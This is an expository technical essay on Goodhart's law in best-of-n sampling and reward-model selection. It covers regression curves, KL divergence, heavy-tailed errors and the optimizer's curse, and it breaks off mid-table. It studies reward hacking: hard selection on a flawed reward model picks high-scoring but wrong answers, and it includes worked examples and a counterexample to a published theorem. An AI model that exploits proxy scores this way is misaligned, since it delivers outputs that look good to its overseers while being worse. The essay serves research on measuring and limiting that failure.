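# Which Goodhart results follow from selection on a noisy proxy alone, and hold for neural networks

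## What does a selection argument assume, and what does it leave out?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to make choices. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

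The law appears in a simple form when people choose among a language model's outputs. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a school maths problem. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score meant to track its quality, and a program keeps the highest-scoring answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this use of a reward model reranking, and it requires no further training of the language model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, ran the procedure on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with three language models and 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions. As the number of answers per question grew, the average score of the kept answers continued to rise, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell.

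Some explanations of such a curve use only the statistics of selection. Others rely on theorems about what a learner can represent or where its training ends up, and those theorems describe deep neural networks poorly. To tell the two kinds apart, we need to know exactly what a selection argument assumes.

### The quantities

V is the true value of an answer, meaning whatever the selector wants from it. On a maths problem, V can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. U is the proxy score, here the reward model's score, and X = U − V is the error. The base distribution is the distribution of candidates before any selection, here the answers the language model gives to that one question. Each candidate has a U and a V, so the base distribution determines their joint distribution.

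Defining X assumes nothing about how good the reward model is, because any two numbers have a difference. The assumptions are about how X behaves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume X is independent of V for most of their paper. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) need independence for three of the six theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and they think real reward models probably violate it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow candidates other than answers, including research papers, strategic plans, and the weights of neural networks after 100,000 steps of training. In each case, the relevant joint distribution is the one among candidates that compete with each other. For example, a reward model's scores could correlate with correctness over a whole test set because they separate easy questions from hard ones well, yet be useless for ranking 100 answers to the same question.

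### Three models of selection

The simplest selector keeps every candidate whose score meets a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use this as their basic model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Kwa and colleagues also study this rule, using the average of V given that U is at least t, and suggest that it could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the same rule as keeping the top fraction α of scores.

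Best-of-n draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Let q be a candidate's score rank, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. A candidate of rank q wins only if the other n − 1 draws all rank lower, which has probability q^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner. So best-of-n multiplies that candidate's base probability by n·q^(n−1). For n = 100, this factor is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile, 0.62 at the 95th, and about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ at the median.

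Exponential tilting multiplies each candidate's base probability by exp(λU) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger λ means harder selection. When language models are trained on rewards, the usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of this objective, a known result restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The optimum exists only if the average of exp(λU) under the base distribution is finite.

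That penalty is the KL divergence, which also serves as a common scale for the three selectors. For a selected distribution P and a base distribution Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

It is the average, over candidates from P, of the log of the factor by which selection changed their probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the factor is n·q^(n−1), so the divergence is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average log q. That average equals −1/n, which gives

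KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 4.605 − 0.990, or about 3.62 nats.

The formula assumes that scores have no ties. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves it exact when scores vary continuously and each answer has its own score. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper bound. For example, suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one scored 0 and the other 1. The formula keeps growing with n, but best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. Beirami and colleagues also prove that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 100, the overshoot is therefore below 0.01 nats if every answer has probability under about 5 in 10 million. It is reasonable to expect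 this of worked solutions several sentences long, but not of one-word replies.

The table compares the three selectors. Its last column gives how much each raises the average score when all three use 3.62 nats and base scores are normal with standard deviation σ.

| Selector | Factor applied to base probability | KL divergence | Rise in average score at 3.62 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, top fraction α | 1/α above the cut, 0 below | log(1/α) | 2.31σ (α = 2.7%) |
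| Best-of-n | n·q^(n−1) | log n − (n−1)/n | 2.51σ (n = 100) |
| Tilting | exp(λU), rescaled | λ²σ²/2 for normal scores | 2.69σ (λσ = 2.69) |

Tilting gives the highest average score at a given divergence by construction, but best-of-n is close, and people often treat the two as interchangeable. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show when the two coincide exactly for a single draw with continuous scores. The scores must have a maximum b, and the fraction of candidates scoring below u must be exp(λ(u − b)/(n − 1)), which means that the gap between b and the score is exponentially distributed. Raising that fraction to the power n − 1 gives the best-of-n factor, which is then proportional to the tilting factor exp(λu). They also show that the divergence per token between the two vanishes for very long outputs, assuming that the reward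 is a sum of contributions from neighbouring tokens. That assumption need not hold for a reward model that judges a whole answer.

Selection methods also differ in whether they depend on the scale of the scores. Thresholds on a top fraction and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so replacing every U by its logarithm, or by any other increasing function, does not change which answers are selected. Tilting uses the sizes of the scores, so the replacement changes its result. The replacement also changes the error X, so any statement about the size of the error depends partly on the scale chosen for the score.

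### Tails

Whether hard selection helps, has no effect or does harm can depend on how quickly the probability of an extreme error falls as the error gets larger. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. This means that its upper tail falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed.

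The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed, although the exponential, with P(X > x) = e^(−x), is on the border between light and heavy tails. The Pareto distribution, whose tail is a power such as P(X > x) = x^(−2), is heavy-tailed. Moving from x = 5 to x = 10 divides the tail probability by about 4 × 10¹⁶ for a standard normal variable, by 148 for the exponential and by 4 for this Pareto.

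Some theorems require a distribution to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. It means that for two independent draws, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. The limit is 2 because a huge sum almost always comes from one huge draw, and either draw could be the huge one. The Pareto distribution is subexponential, but the exponential with rate 1 is not, since its ratio is 1 + x, which grows without bound. Statisticians also use "sub-exponential" for tails no heavier than an exponential, which is nearly the reverse, and Mroueh uses the word that way. Here it always has the first meaning.

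A language model with a limited output length has finitely many possible answers, so their scores have a maximum and strictly cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and count scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover. Whether a real reward model's scores count as heavy-tailed can therefore differ between the range that 100 draws reach and the range that a million draws reach.

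### Garrabrant's four types

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) and his later paper with Manheim call a Goodhart effect regressional when selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In their model, a score equals the true value plus normal noise. A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and positive noise, which makes the score overstate the value. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height helps, but a random seven-foot person would probably not be as good as the best player, who is shorter.

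The effect is extremal when candidates with extreme scores differ from the ordinary candidates in which the relation between score and value was observed. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A rule that is accurate in the observed range may be too simple to stay accurate outside it, or the relation itself may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.

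Garrabrant also gives an abstract case in which selection alone, without any tampering, produces the extremal effect. U and V are correlated normal variables centred on zero, and we discard every point outside a large circle around the origin. We then draw many points and keep the one with the highest U. At first, drawing more points raises both the winner's U and V. With enough draws, though, the winner lies near the point on the circle where U is largest, and V there is zero, its average without selection.

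The remaining two types require more than selection. Causal Goodhart arises when the selector intervenes to change the proxy, and adversarial Goodhart arises when another agent exploits the selector's choice of proxy.

### Two premises from learning theory

A capacity assumption limits the complexity of the functions a learner can choose from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical version. A class of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some classifier in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. If it is finite, then with enough independent training data, there is a high probability that every classifier in the class has a training error close to its error on new data. This property is called uniform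 convergence, and for yes-or-no classifiers it holds only if the VC dimension is finite. It makes training error a good estimate of error on new data, whichever classifier the learner returns. The number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity, since the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Deep networks fit this premise poorly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the CIFAR10 image labels with random ones and trained standard networks on them. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy in training but only 9.78% on test images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels and no regularisation (techniques added to discourage overfitting), the same network again reached 100% in training and got 85.75% of test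 images right. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.20%. A class of networks that can fit random labels this well is too rich for the classical bounds to be useful, yet the network generalises when the labels are real.

The random-label runs suggest that training is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of the class, because the same training procedure found the weights that fit the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct cases where uniform convergence fails even when it is applied only to the classifiers that gradient descent outputs. These classifiers all have test error below some small ε, yet the best bound that uniform convergence gives on the error gap is above 1 − ε. The theorems are still correct, but Sterkenburg and colleagues stress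 that their premises do not hold in these cases, so their conclusions do not apply. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes another kind of guarantee, PAC-Bayes bounds, that is useful for networks of the size people train on handwritten digits.

A convergence assumption says that training reaches a specified solution, such as the global optimum of its objective. Gradient descent with suitable steps does this when the objective is convex, but a neural network's objective is not. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee for non-convex objectives is only that gradient descent approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a saddle point. Stronger results exist for special cases, under certain conditions. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) treats shallow networks in the limit of infinitely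 many hidden neurons and proves that if the training dynamics converge, they converge to a global minimum, but it assumes that they converge. In practice, networks often do drive training error to zero, as the random-label experiments show. The main problem with the assumption is therefore that nobody can derive it for the networks people use.

### Why the 100 answers need neither

Go back to the language model and its reward model. By the time selection starts, both networks have fixed weights. One produces answers with certain probabilities, the other attaches a score to each, and together with the question of what counts as correct they determine a joint distribution of U and V. Let m(q) be the average true value among answers of score rank q. This is the regression curve. With no ties, the expected true value of the kept answer is

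E[V | best-of-n] = ∫₀¹ m(q) · n·q^(n−1) dq,

and for the top fraction α it is the plain average of m(q) over the ranks from 1 − α to 1. The number of functions the reward model could have represented does not appear in either expression. Neither does the path by which it got its weights.

The formula still holds for a reward model that has memorised random labels, which is what breaks the classical bounds. Suppose the model's scores on fresh answers carry no information about V. Then m(q) is flat, the integral has the same value for every n, and best-of-100 does exactly as well as taking the first answer.

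Schweisthal and colleagues use the same structure to estimate how well best-of-n performs when a language model is available only through an interface that hides its weights and answer probabilities. This works because a version of the factor n·q^(n−1) that allows for repeated answers depends only on score ranks, which they can estimate by drawing more answers and counting.

The argument still requires the n draws to be independent and come from the same distribution, the reward model to stay fixed during selection, and V to have a finite average. For sampled answers, an engineer can arrange the first two.

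A selection argument leaves out the shape of m(q). With a working theory of generalisation, we could predict something about how closely U follows V on answers the reward model has never seen. A selection argument takes that relation as given, so we have to measure it or assume something about it. In the GSM8K runs, the scores alone would not have been enough to locate the peak in accuracy. The argument also needs the convergence premise again if we train the language model on U instead of sampling from the model, because the tilted distribution is the optimum of the training objective and a real run may stop somewhere else.

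## What follows from selecting on a noisy score, whatever the noise?

Some results hold for a regression curve of any shape and for errors with any tail and any dependence on the true value. They concern how the curve determines the expected true value of the selected candidate, when one more draw is worth taking, and why the winner's score is usually too high.

### Selection averages the regression curve

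Take any rule that looks at a candidate only through its score. Such a rule multiplies the base probability of every candidate with score u by the same factor w(u), and these factors average to one over the base distribution. Let g(u) be the average true value among candidates with score u. The expected true value of a selected candidate is then

E[w(U)·V] = E[w(U)·g(U)].

To see why, sort the candidates into groups with equal scores. The rule can favour one group over another, but it treats all members of a group alike, so each group contributes its average. Subtracting E[V], the value without selection, gives the gain:

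gain = Cov(w(U), g(U)).

Selection helps or harms depending on whether the rule favours scores where the regression curve is high or low. If the curve never falls, any rule that favours higher scores does at least as well as no selection.

The curve also limits the accuracy that selection can reach. If at most 70% of the answers at every score level are correct, no choice of threshold, n or λ can raise accuracy above 70%, even if the model writes thousands of correct answers.

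When we select every candidate that scores above a threshold, raising the threshold slightly discards the candidates just above it. This lowers the average true value of the selected candidates exactly when the discarded ones are better, on average, than those that remain.

Under exponential tilting, expected true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V in the tilted distribution, wherever that distribution exists and the averages are finite. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary covariance among unselected candidates. So if tilting is possible at all and the proxy correlates positively with the true value, a little tilting raises expected true value. The initial covariance does not determine what happens at large λ, because tilting changes the distribution of candidates over which the covariance is taken.

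The identity fails if the rule uses information other than the score. Suppose the program that picks an answer also drops answers over 500 words. Two answers with the same score can then get different factors, and if long answers are more often correct than short ones with the same score, g(u) overstates the average true value of the answers the program picks. We would need the average true value at each combination of score and length.

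### Best-of-n depends only on ranks

For best-of-n, the identity becomes the earlier formula, in which expected true value is the integral of m(q)·n·q^(n−1) over all ranks q. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves it using only the order of the scores and the assumption that ties have probability zero. The formula therefore doesn't depend separately on the proxy's own tail, and a heavy-tailed error can matter only by changing m(q).

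For example, let m(q) = q up to rank 0.99 and m(q) = 0 above it. This reward model ranks answers well except in the top 1%, where every answer is worthless. The integral is n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1).

| Draws n | Expected true value | The same without the defect, m(q) = q throughout | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 63% |
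| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.999 | 99.996% |

The value is highest at n = 9 and n = 10, which tie exactly. From n = 69 onwards, it is below the 0.49 we would get by taking the first answer.

This reward model would look excellent in a check on ordinary answers, where the correlation between q and m(q) is 0.94. But that correlation shows only that a second draw helps, because the gain from best-of-2 over a single draw is 2·Cov(q, m(q)). The gain from later draws depends increasingly on m(q) at the highest ranks. Gui and colleagues therefore object to grading reward models by preference accuracy or average margin, both of which average over ranks that best-of-n almost never picks when n is large.

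If two regression curves agree except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their expected true values under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of V. For δ = 0.01 and a range of 1, the bound is 0.096 at n = 10 and 0.634 at n = 100. The actual differences in the example are 0.095 and 0.631, so the bound is nearly tight in this case. A defect in the top fraction δ of ranks starts to matter when n reaches roughly 1/δ.

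This limits what we can learn from stored answers. Suppose we have K answers to a question, with their scores and true values. If we draw n of them without replacement, the answer with the jth-lowest score has the highest score in the sample with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the true values by these probabilities gives an estimate of best-of-n for every n up to K. For tied scores, Gui and colleagues average the true values within the tie. But with 50 stored answers from the example, there is a 61% chance that none comes from the top 1%. The estimated curve would then probably keep rising, and extrapolating it to n = 1,000 would be a mistake.

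### What one more draw is worth

An extra draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. For the result to move from below rank q to above it, all n earlier draws must have ranked below q, which has probability q^n, and the new one must rank above q, which has probability 1 − q. Adding up the rises and falls of m that the result jumps across, Gui and colleagues obtain

gain from draw n + 1 = ∫ q^n (1 − q) dm(q),

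where dm(q) is the change in m at rank q. The weight q^n(1 − q) is largest at q = n/(n+1). So the tenth draw depends mostly on how m changes around rank 0.9, and the hundredth on how it changes around rank 0.99. In the example, the tenth draw gains 0.0090 from the rising part of the curve and loses 0.0090 at the drop, which is why n = 9 and n = 10 tie.

If m never falls, no term in this integral is negative, so more draws never lower the expected true value. Suppose instead that m rises up to some rank q* and falls from there on. Divide the integral by q*^n, which does not change its sign. Each change in m at rank q then has weight (q/q*)^n·(1 − q). As n grows, this weight shrinks for the rises below q* and grows for the falls above it, so once an extra draw fails to raise the expected true value, no later draw will raise it. The expected true value therefore has a single peak, and we can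 stop at the first n where it no longer rises.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the expected true value under best-of-n never has more turning points in n than the regression curve m has in q, though it can have fewer.

### Does true value always have a single peak?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They replace each score by its rank q, scaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, so the best-of-n winner's rank has a Beta(n, 1) distribution, with density n·q^(n−1). Their theorem covers methods with one strength setting, such as n, that meet two main conditions. When the setting increases, the ratio of the new density to the old one must rise with rank, which shifts probability towards higher ranks. The rate of change of the log density with respect to the setting must also rise with rank. Best-of-n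 meets both conditions. The theorem states that for any bounded, non-negative true value, the expected true value is either monotone in the setting or has exactly one turning point.

This is false as stated. Let m(q) be 1 for ranks between 0.4 and 0.8 and for ranks above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true value is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 2, 0.18 at n = 15 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The counterexample doesn't depend on the jumps in m, because smoothing them would change these numbers only slightly. The proof misapplies a theorem of Karlin's about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as a setting changes. In the proof, the function changes with the setting too.

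Khalaf and colleagues also use the slope of m at the lowest and highest ranks to sort the possible behaviours into steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. The example with the worthless top 1% has slope 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top, so it counts as steady improvement under their classification, even though the value peaks at nine or ten draws and then collapses. The slope at the bottom is also a poor guide to whether a second draw helps, because at n = 1 every rank has equal weight.

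The claim does hold when m has a single peak, by the argument above. The single peak is an assumption about the reward model and the answers, and it may fail when m is averaged over questions. Gui and colleagues give the example of a set with easy and hard questions, in which m peaks at a lower rank for the easy ones. The averaged curve can then have two peaks even though each question's curve has one. The best-of-n formula still holds for the average, but stopping at the first peak may no longer be optimal.

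Khalaf and colleagues build a tuning method, HedgeTune, on the single-peak claim. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values, converts the scores to ranks, and looks for the n at which

∫₀¹ m(q)·(1 + n·ln q)·q^(n−1) dq = 0.

This equation sets the derivative of the best-of-n formula with respect to n to zero. The factor 1 + n·ln q is negative below rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so at the solution a slight increase in n gains as much from the ranks above this point as it loses from those below. In the worthless-top example, the solution is n ≈ 9.49, which HedgeTune rounds to 9, one of the two best values. If the curve has two humps, the equation may have several solutions, and the method could return a minimum. Computing the whole curve from the same data and picking its highest point is safer.

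Khalaf and colleagues tested the method with a relationship between true value and proxy score that they chose themselves. A small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and a reward model scored them. They set the true value equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. Under best-of-n, the true value rose and then fell as n grew, as it must for a single-peaked curve. They also tried Soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When the true value fell across the top 5% of responses, Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

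In a second test, they trained small reward models on preference labels generated by a larger reward model, which stood in for the true value. In some runs with 25% of the labels corrupted, the true value peaked and then fell. In others, the small model disagreed with the larger one from the start, and the best setting was no selection. These runs illustrate how the method is used, but they do not show how often regression curves bend down in practice. Measuring that requires an audit of real candidate pools.

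### The optimizer's curse

The results so far are about the winner's true value, and another classical result compares that value with the winner's score. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

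Suppose n candidates have true values V₁, …, Vₙ and scores U₁, …, Uₙ. The premise is that each score is unbiased given the true values:

E[Uᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every i.

The proof compares s, the candidate with the highest score, with b, the candidate with the highest true value. A fixed rule breaks ties in true value.

1. Since s has the highest score, U_s ≥ U_b.
2. Since b has the highest true value, V_s ≤ V_b.
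3. Subtracting gives U_s − V_s ≥ U_b − V_b.
4. Now hold the true values fixed and average over the noise in the scores. The noise has no influence on which candidate is b, so by the premise the right-hand side averages to zero.

Therefore E[U_s − V_s] ≥ 0. The inequality is strict if scores never tie and s and b differ with positive probability. The premise alone does not imply that this expectation is zero, because the noise helps determine which candidate is s.

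The proof assumes that the averages exist, but nothing else about the tails. The errors can be correlated across candidates, and their spread can vary with the true value. The scores can come from a neural network or any other source.

The size of the overstatement depends on how far apart the candidates are. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with equally spaced true values and independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The original paper gave wrong figures for this simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, replaced them with larger ones:

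| Gap between true values | Average overstatement, as first published | Average overstatement, corrected | Chance of choosing the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The winning score overstates the winner's true value most when the alternatives are equally good, and then the choice makes no difference. With three alternatives whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, the winning score is too high by about half a standard deviation on average. Picking the highest score still selects the best alternative 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick.

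### An inflated score does not make a bad choice

The theorem bounds the difference between U and V for the winner, but the winner's true value, V, has no bound of its own and can rise, fall or stay the same as the number of draws grows.

- If all candidates are worth zero and the noise is standard normal, the average overstatement grows from 0.85 with 3 candidates to about 2.04 with 30. The winner's true value stays at zero.
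- If V and an independent error are both standard normal, the winner's true value is on average half its score. Going from 3 draws to 100 raises the overstatement from 0.60 to 1.77, and raises the true value by exactly as much.
- Suppose half the answers are correct and always score 1, while each wrong answer scores 9.9 with probability 1% and −0.1 otherwise. Wrong answers then average zero, so the score is unbiased. Best-of-n returns a correct answer with probability 0.995^n − 0.495^n. This is 50% at n = 1, 96% at n = 7, 61% at n = 100 and 0.7% at n = 1,000.

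All three cases satisfy Smith and Winkler's premise, but they have different outcomes because their regression curves differ. The curve is flat in the first case, rises in the second, and drops to zero for the top 0.5% of answers in the third.

Khalaf and colleagues attribute the collapse of true value to the "winner's curse", the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the item's value. The overestimate alone cannot explain a collapse, as the first two cases show, because the regression curve also has to bend down.

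### Does a reward model meet the premise?

For a single question with right and wrong answers, the premise requires the score to average 1 over correct answers and 0 over wrong ones. A raw reward score rarely does, but if correct answers score higher on average, we can shift and stretch the scale until it does. This doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. The theorem then applies to the rescaled score, and the overstatement is measured in the new units. When true value has more than two levels, this rescaling works only if the average score is a linear function of true value.

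We can remove the overstatement altogether with a different rescaling, which replaces each score u with g(u), the average true value at that score. A new score of 0.7 means that 70% of answers with that score are correct. The regression identity implies that the average true value of the selected answers equals their average new score, however hard we select. If g is increasing, best-of-n still picks the same answer, so the rescaling changes only our estimate of that answer's true value.

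"Unbiased" has two meanings here. In Smith and Winkler's premise, the average score at each true value equals that value, E[U | V] = V. For the rescaled score, the average true value at each score equals that score, E[V | U] = U. A score with finite variance can have both properties only if it is perfect, because the first implies E[UV] = E[V²], the second implies E[UV] = E[U²], and together they give E[(U − V)²] = 0.

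Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact measure, though they still expect high-scoring candidates to have higher true values than the rest. But in their model, the score overstates the true values of high-scoring candidates because of its scale, and calibrating it removes the overstatement. Calibration cannot close the gap between the chosen candidate and the one with the highest true value, because that gap comes from missing information.

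In the abstract of their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler recommend a correction along these lines, using Bayesian methods that they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values and replaces each estimate with the average true value given that estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, traces the term to Smith and Winkler and mentions a similar paper that the blogger published a year after theirs, which also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

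When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Candidate A scores 3 with noise variance 4, and candidate B scores 2 with noise variance 1. The corrected values are 3/5 = 0.6 for A and 2/2 = 1.0 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. A selection procedure that uses only a reward model's score cannot make this correction, because it has no information about which scores are noisier.

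Another way to avoid overestimating the winner's value is to measure it again. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value, then swaps the two parts, so the noise that helped the winner win does not enter its estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares such methods for experiments with several treatments and finds that cross-fitting works best when the treatments are similar, which is also the case where Smith and Winkler's simulation shows the largest overstatement. For the 100 maths answers, the equivalent is to check the winning answer with something other than the reward model that chose it.

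## If the error is independent of the true value, when does harder selection stop paying?

Independence means that the error X has the same distribution whatever the candidate's true value V. On a maths problem where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scores of correct answers would have the same distribution as the scores of wrong answers, shifted up by one. This is a strong assumption about a reward model, and drawing the answers independently of each other does not make it true. If it holds, the effect of selection depends only on the distributions of V and X, and the upper tail of X matters most.

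### Normal true value, normal error

Let V and X be independent normal variables with mean zero. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

To derive this, call the fraction b. Under independence Cov(V, U) = Var(V), so V − bU has zero covariance with U. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − bU averages zero at every score u, and V averages bu.

With unit variances, b is 1/2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the scores have standard deviation √2, so the winner of best-of-100 has an average score of about 3.55 and an average true value of about 1.77. Selecting on V directly would give 2.51, so selecting on the noisy score achieves 71% of the possible gain. This percentage is the correlation between U and V, and it is the same for every n. With 10,000 draws, the winner's average true value is about 2.72. It keeps rising as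 n grows, but each additional draw adds less.

In their 2023 blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas discuss this straight line as an objection to the idea that optimising any imperfect proxy hard enough must fail. They accept the calculation but warn against using normal distributions by default, because most real quantities have heavier tails.

### Independent error cannot do harm below baseline

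For any distributions with finite averages, a rule that favours higher scores makes expected true value at least as high as it would be without selection. A rule favours higher scores if w(u), which as before is the factor by which it multiplies the probability of candidates with score u, never falls as u rises.

1. Take two candidates with true values v₁ > v₂ and give both the same error x. The first has the higher score, so w(v₁ + x) ≥ w(v₂ + x).
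2. The product (w(v₁ + x) − w(v₂ + x))·(v₁ − v₂) is therefore never negative, whichever of the two is larger.
3. Averaged over independent draws of v₁ and v₂, this product equals twice the covariance of w(V + x) and V. So that covariance is at least zero for each fixed x.
4. Because V has the same distribution at every x, averaging these covariances over x gives Cov(w(U), V), which is the gain from selection.

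The argument covers thresholds, best-of-n, and exponential tilting when the tilted distribution exists. Kwa and Thomas prove the threshold case in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to their post. If we fix X = x, the condition U ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and discarding low values of V can only raise its average.

The result also holds if the score is any increasing function of V + X, since a rule that favours high values of one also favours high values of the other. So if the selected answers are worse on average than unselected ones, by more than chance would explain, no increasing function of the score equals the true value plus independent error.

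The baseline is only a floor, though. Selection can raise expected true value and then, as it gets harder, give the whole gain back.

### Log-concave error: harder selection never hurts

A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, meaning it never bends upwards. The normal, exponential, uniform and logistic densities are log-concave, but the Pareto, log-normal and Student t densities are not.

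If the density f of the error is log-concave, the regression curve g(u) never falls. Among candidates with score u, the probability of true value v is proportional to p(v)·f(u − v), where p(v) is its base probability. Moving to a higher score u′ multiplies this by

f(u′ − v) / f(u − v),

apart from a constant. The logarithm of this ratio has slope (log f)′(u − v) − (log f)′(u′ − v) in v. For a log-concave f, the slope of log f never rises from left to right, and u − v lies to the left of u′ − v, so the difference is at least zero. Moving to a higher score therefore shifts weight towards higher true values, and by the same pairing of candidates as before, it cannot lower the average.

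Harder selection then cannot lower expected true value either. Raising a threshold, adding a draw to best-of-n and increasing λ in a tilt all multiply the existing weights by a factor that never falls as the score rises. This shifts weight toward higher scores, where expected true value is at least as high. The result assumes nothing about V except that its average is finite.

Harder selection can lower the expected true value even when the error has light tails. Suppose the true value V is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the independent error X is 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%. This error is bounded, so it has no tail at all. Picking the candidate with the highest V + X out of n gives V = 1 with probability 0.80 at n = 4, 0.74 at n = 13 and 0.994 at n = 100. The probability rises at first because more draws make the winner likelier to score 1 rather than 0. It then falls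 as candidates scoring 10 or 11 start to win, because those scoring 10 have V = 0. It rises again once there are enough draws that at least one candidate probably scores 11.

### The same choice under three kinds of error

Keep V at 0 or 1 with equal odds, and select every candidate that scores at least t. A candidate with V = 1 passes if X ≥ t − 1 and a candidate with V = 0 passes if X ≥ t. The odds that a selected candidate has V = 1 are therefore

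r(t) = P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t),

and E[V | U ≥ t] = r/(1 + r). Everything depends on how much one extra unit of true value improves a candidate's chance of passing.

For power-law error with P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1, the ratio P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t) is (t/(t − 1))³ for t ≥ 2, which falls towards 1 as t grows. For exponential error with rate 1, the ratio is e, about 2.72, for every t ≥ 1. For standard normal error, it grows without limit as t increases.

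| Threshold t | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error | Share selected under power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.9999 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 in a million |

Under power-law error, expected true value peaks at t = 2 and then falls back to the baseline of 0.5. At t = 100, two candidates that differ by one unit of true value have almost the same chance of passing, because an error that reaches 99 has a 97% chance of reaching 100.

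The power-law error also has the smallest variance of the three (0.75, against 1 for the other two), so before selection the proxy with that error has the highest correlation with true value (0.50, against 0.45). Someone who chose the proxy with the highest correlation on ordinary candidates would get the one that is worst under hard selection.

### A large sum usually has one large term

When V can take many values, a high score can come from a moderately high true value plus a moderately large error, or from just one of the two being very large. Which is most likely depends on the tails of their distributions. Suppose two independent draws from the same distribution must add up to at least 10.

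| Distribution | One given draw is above 10 | Both draws are above 5 |
|---|---|---|
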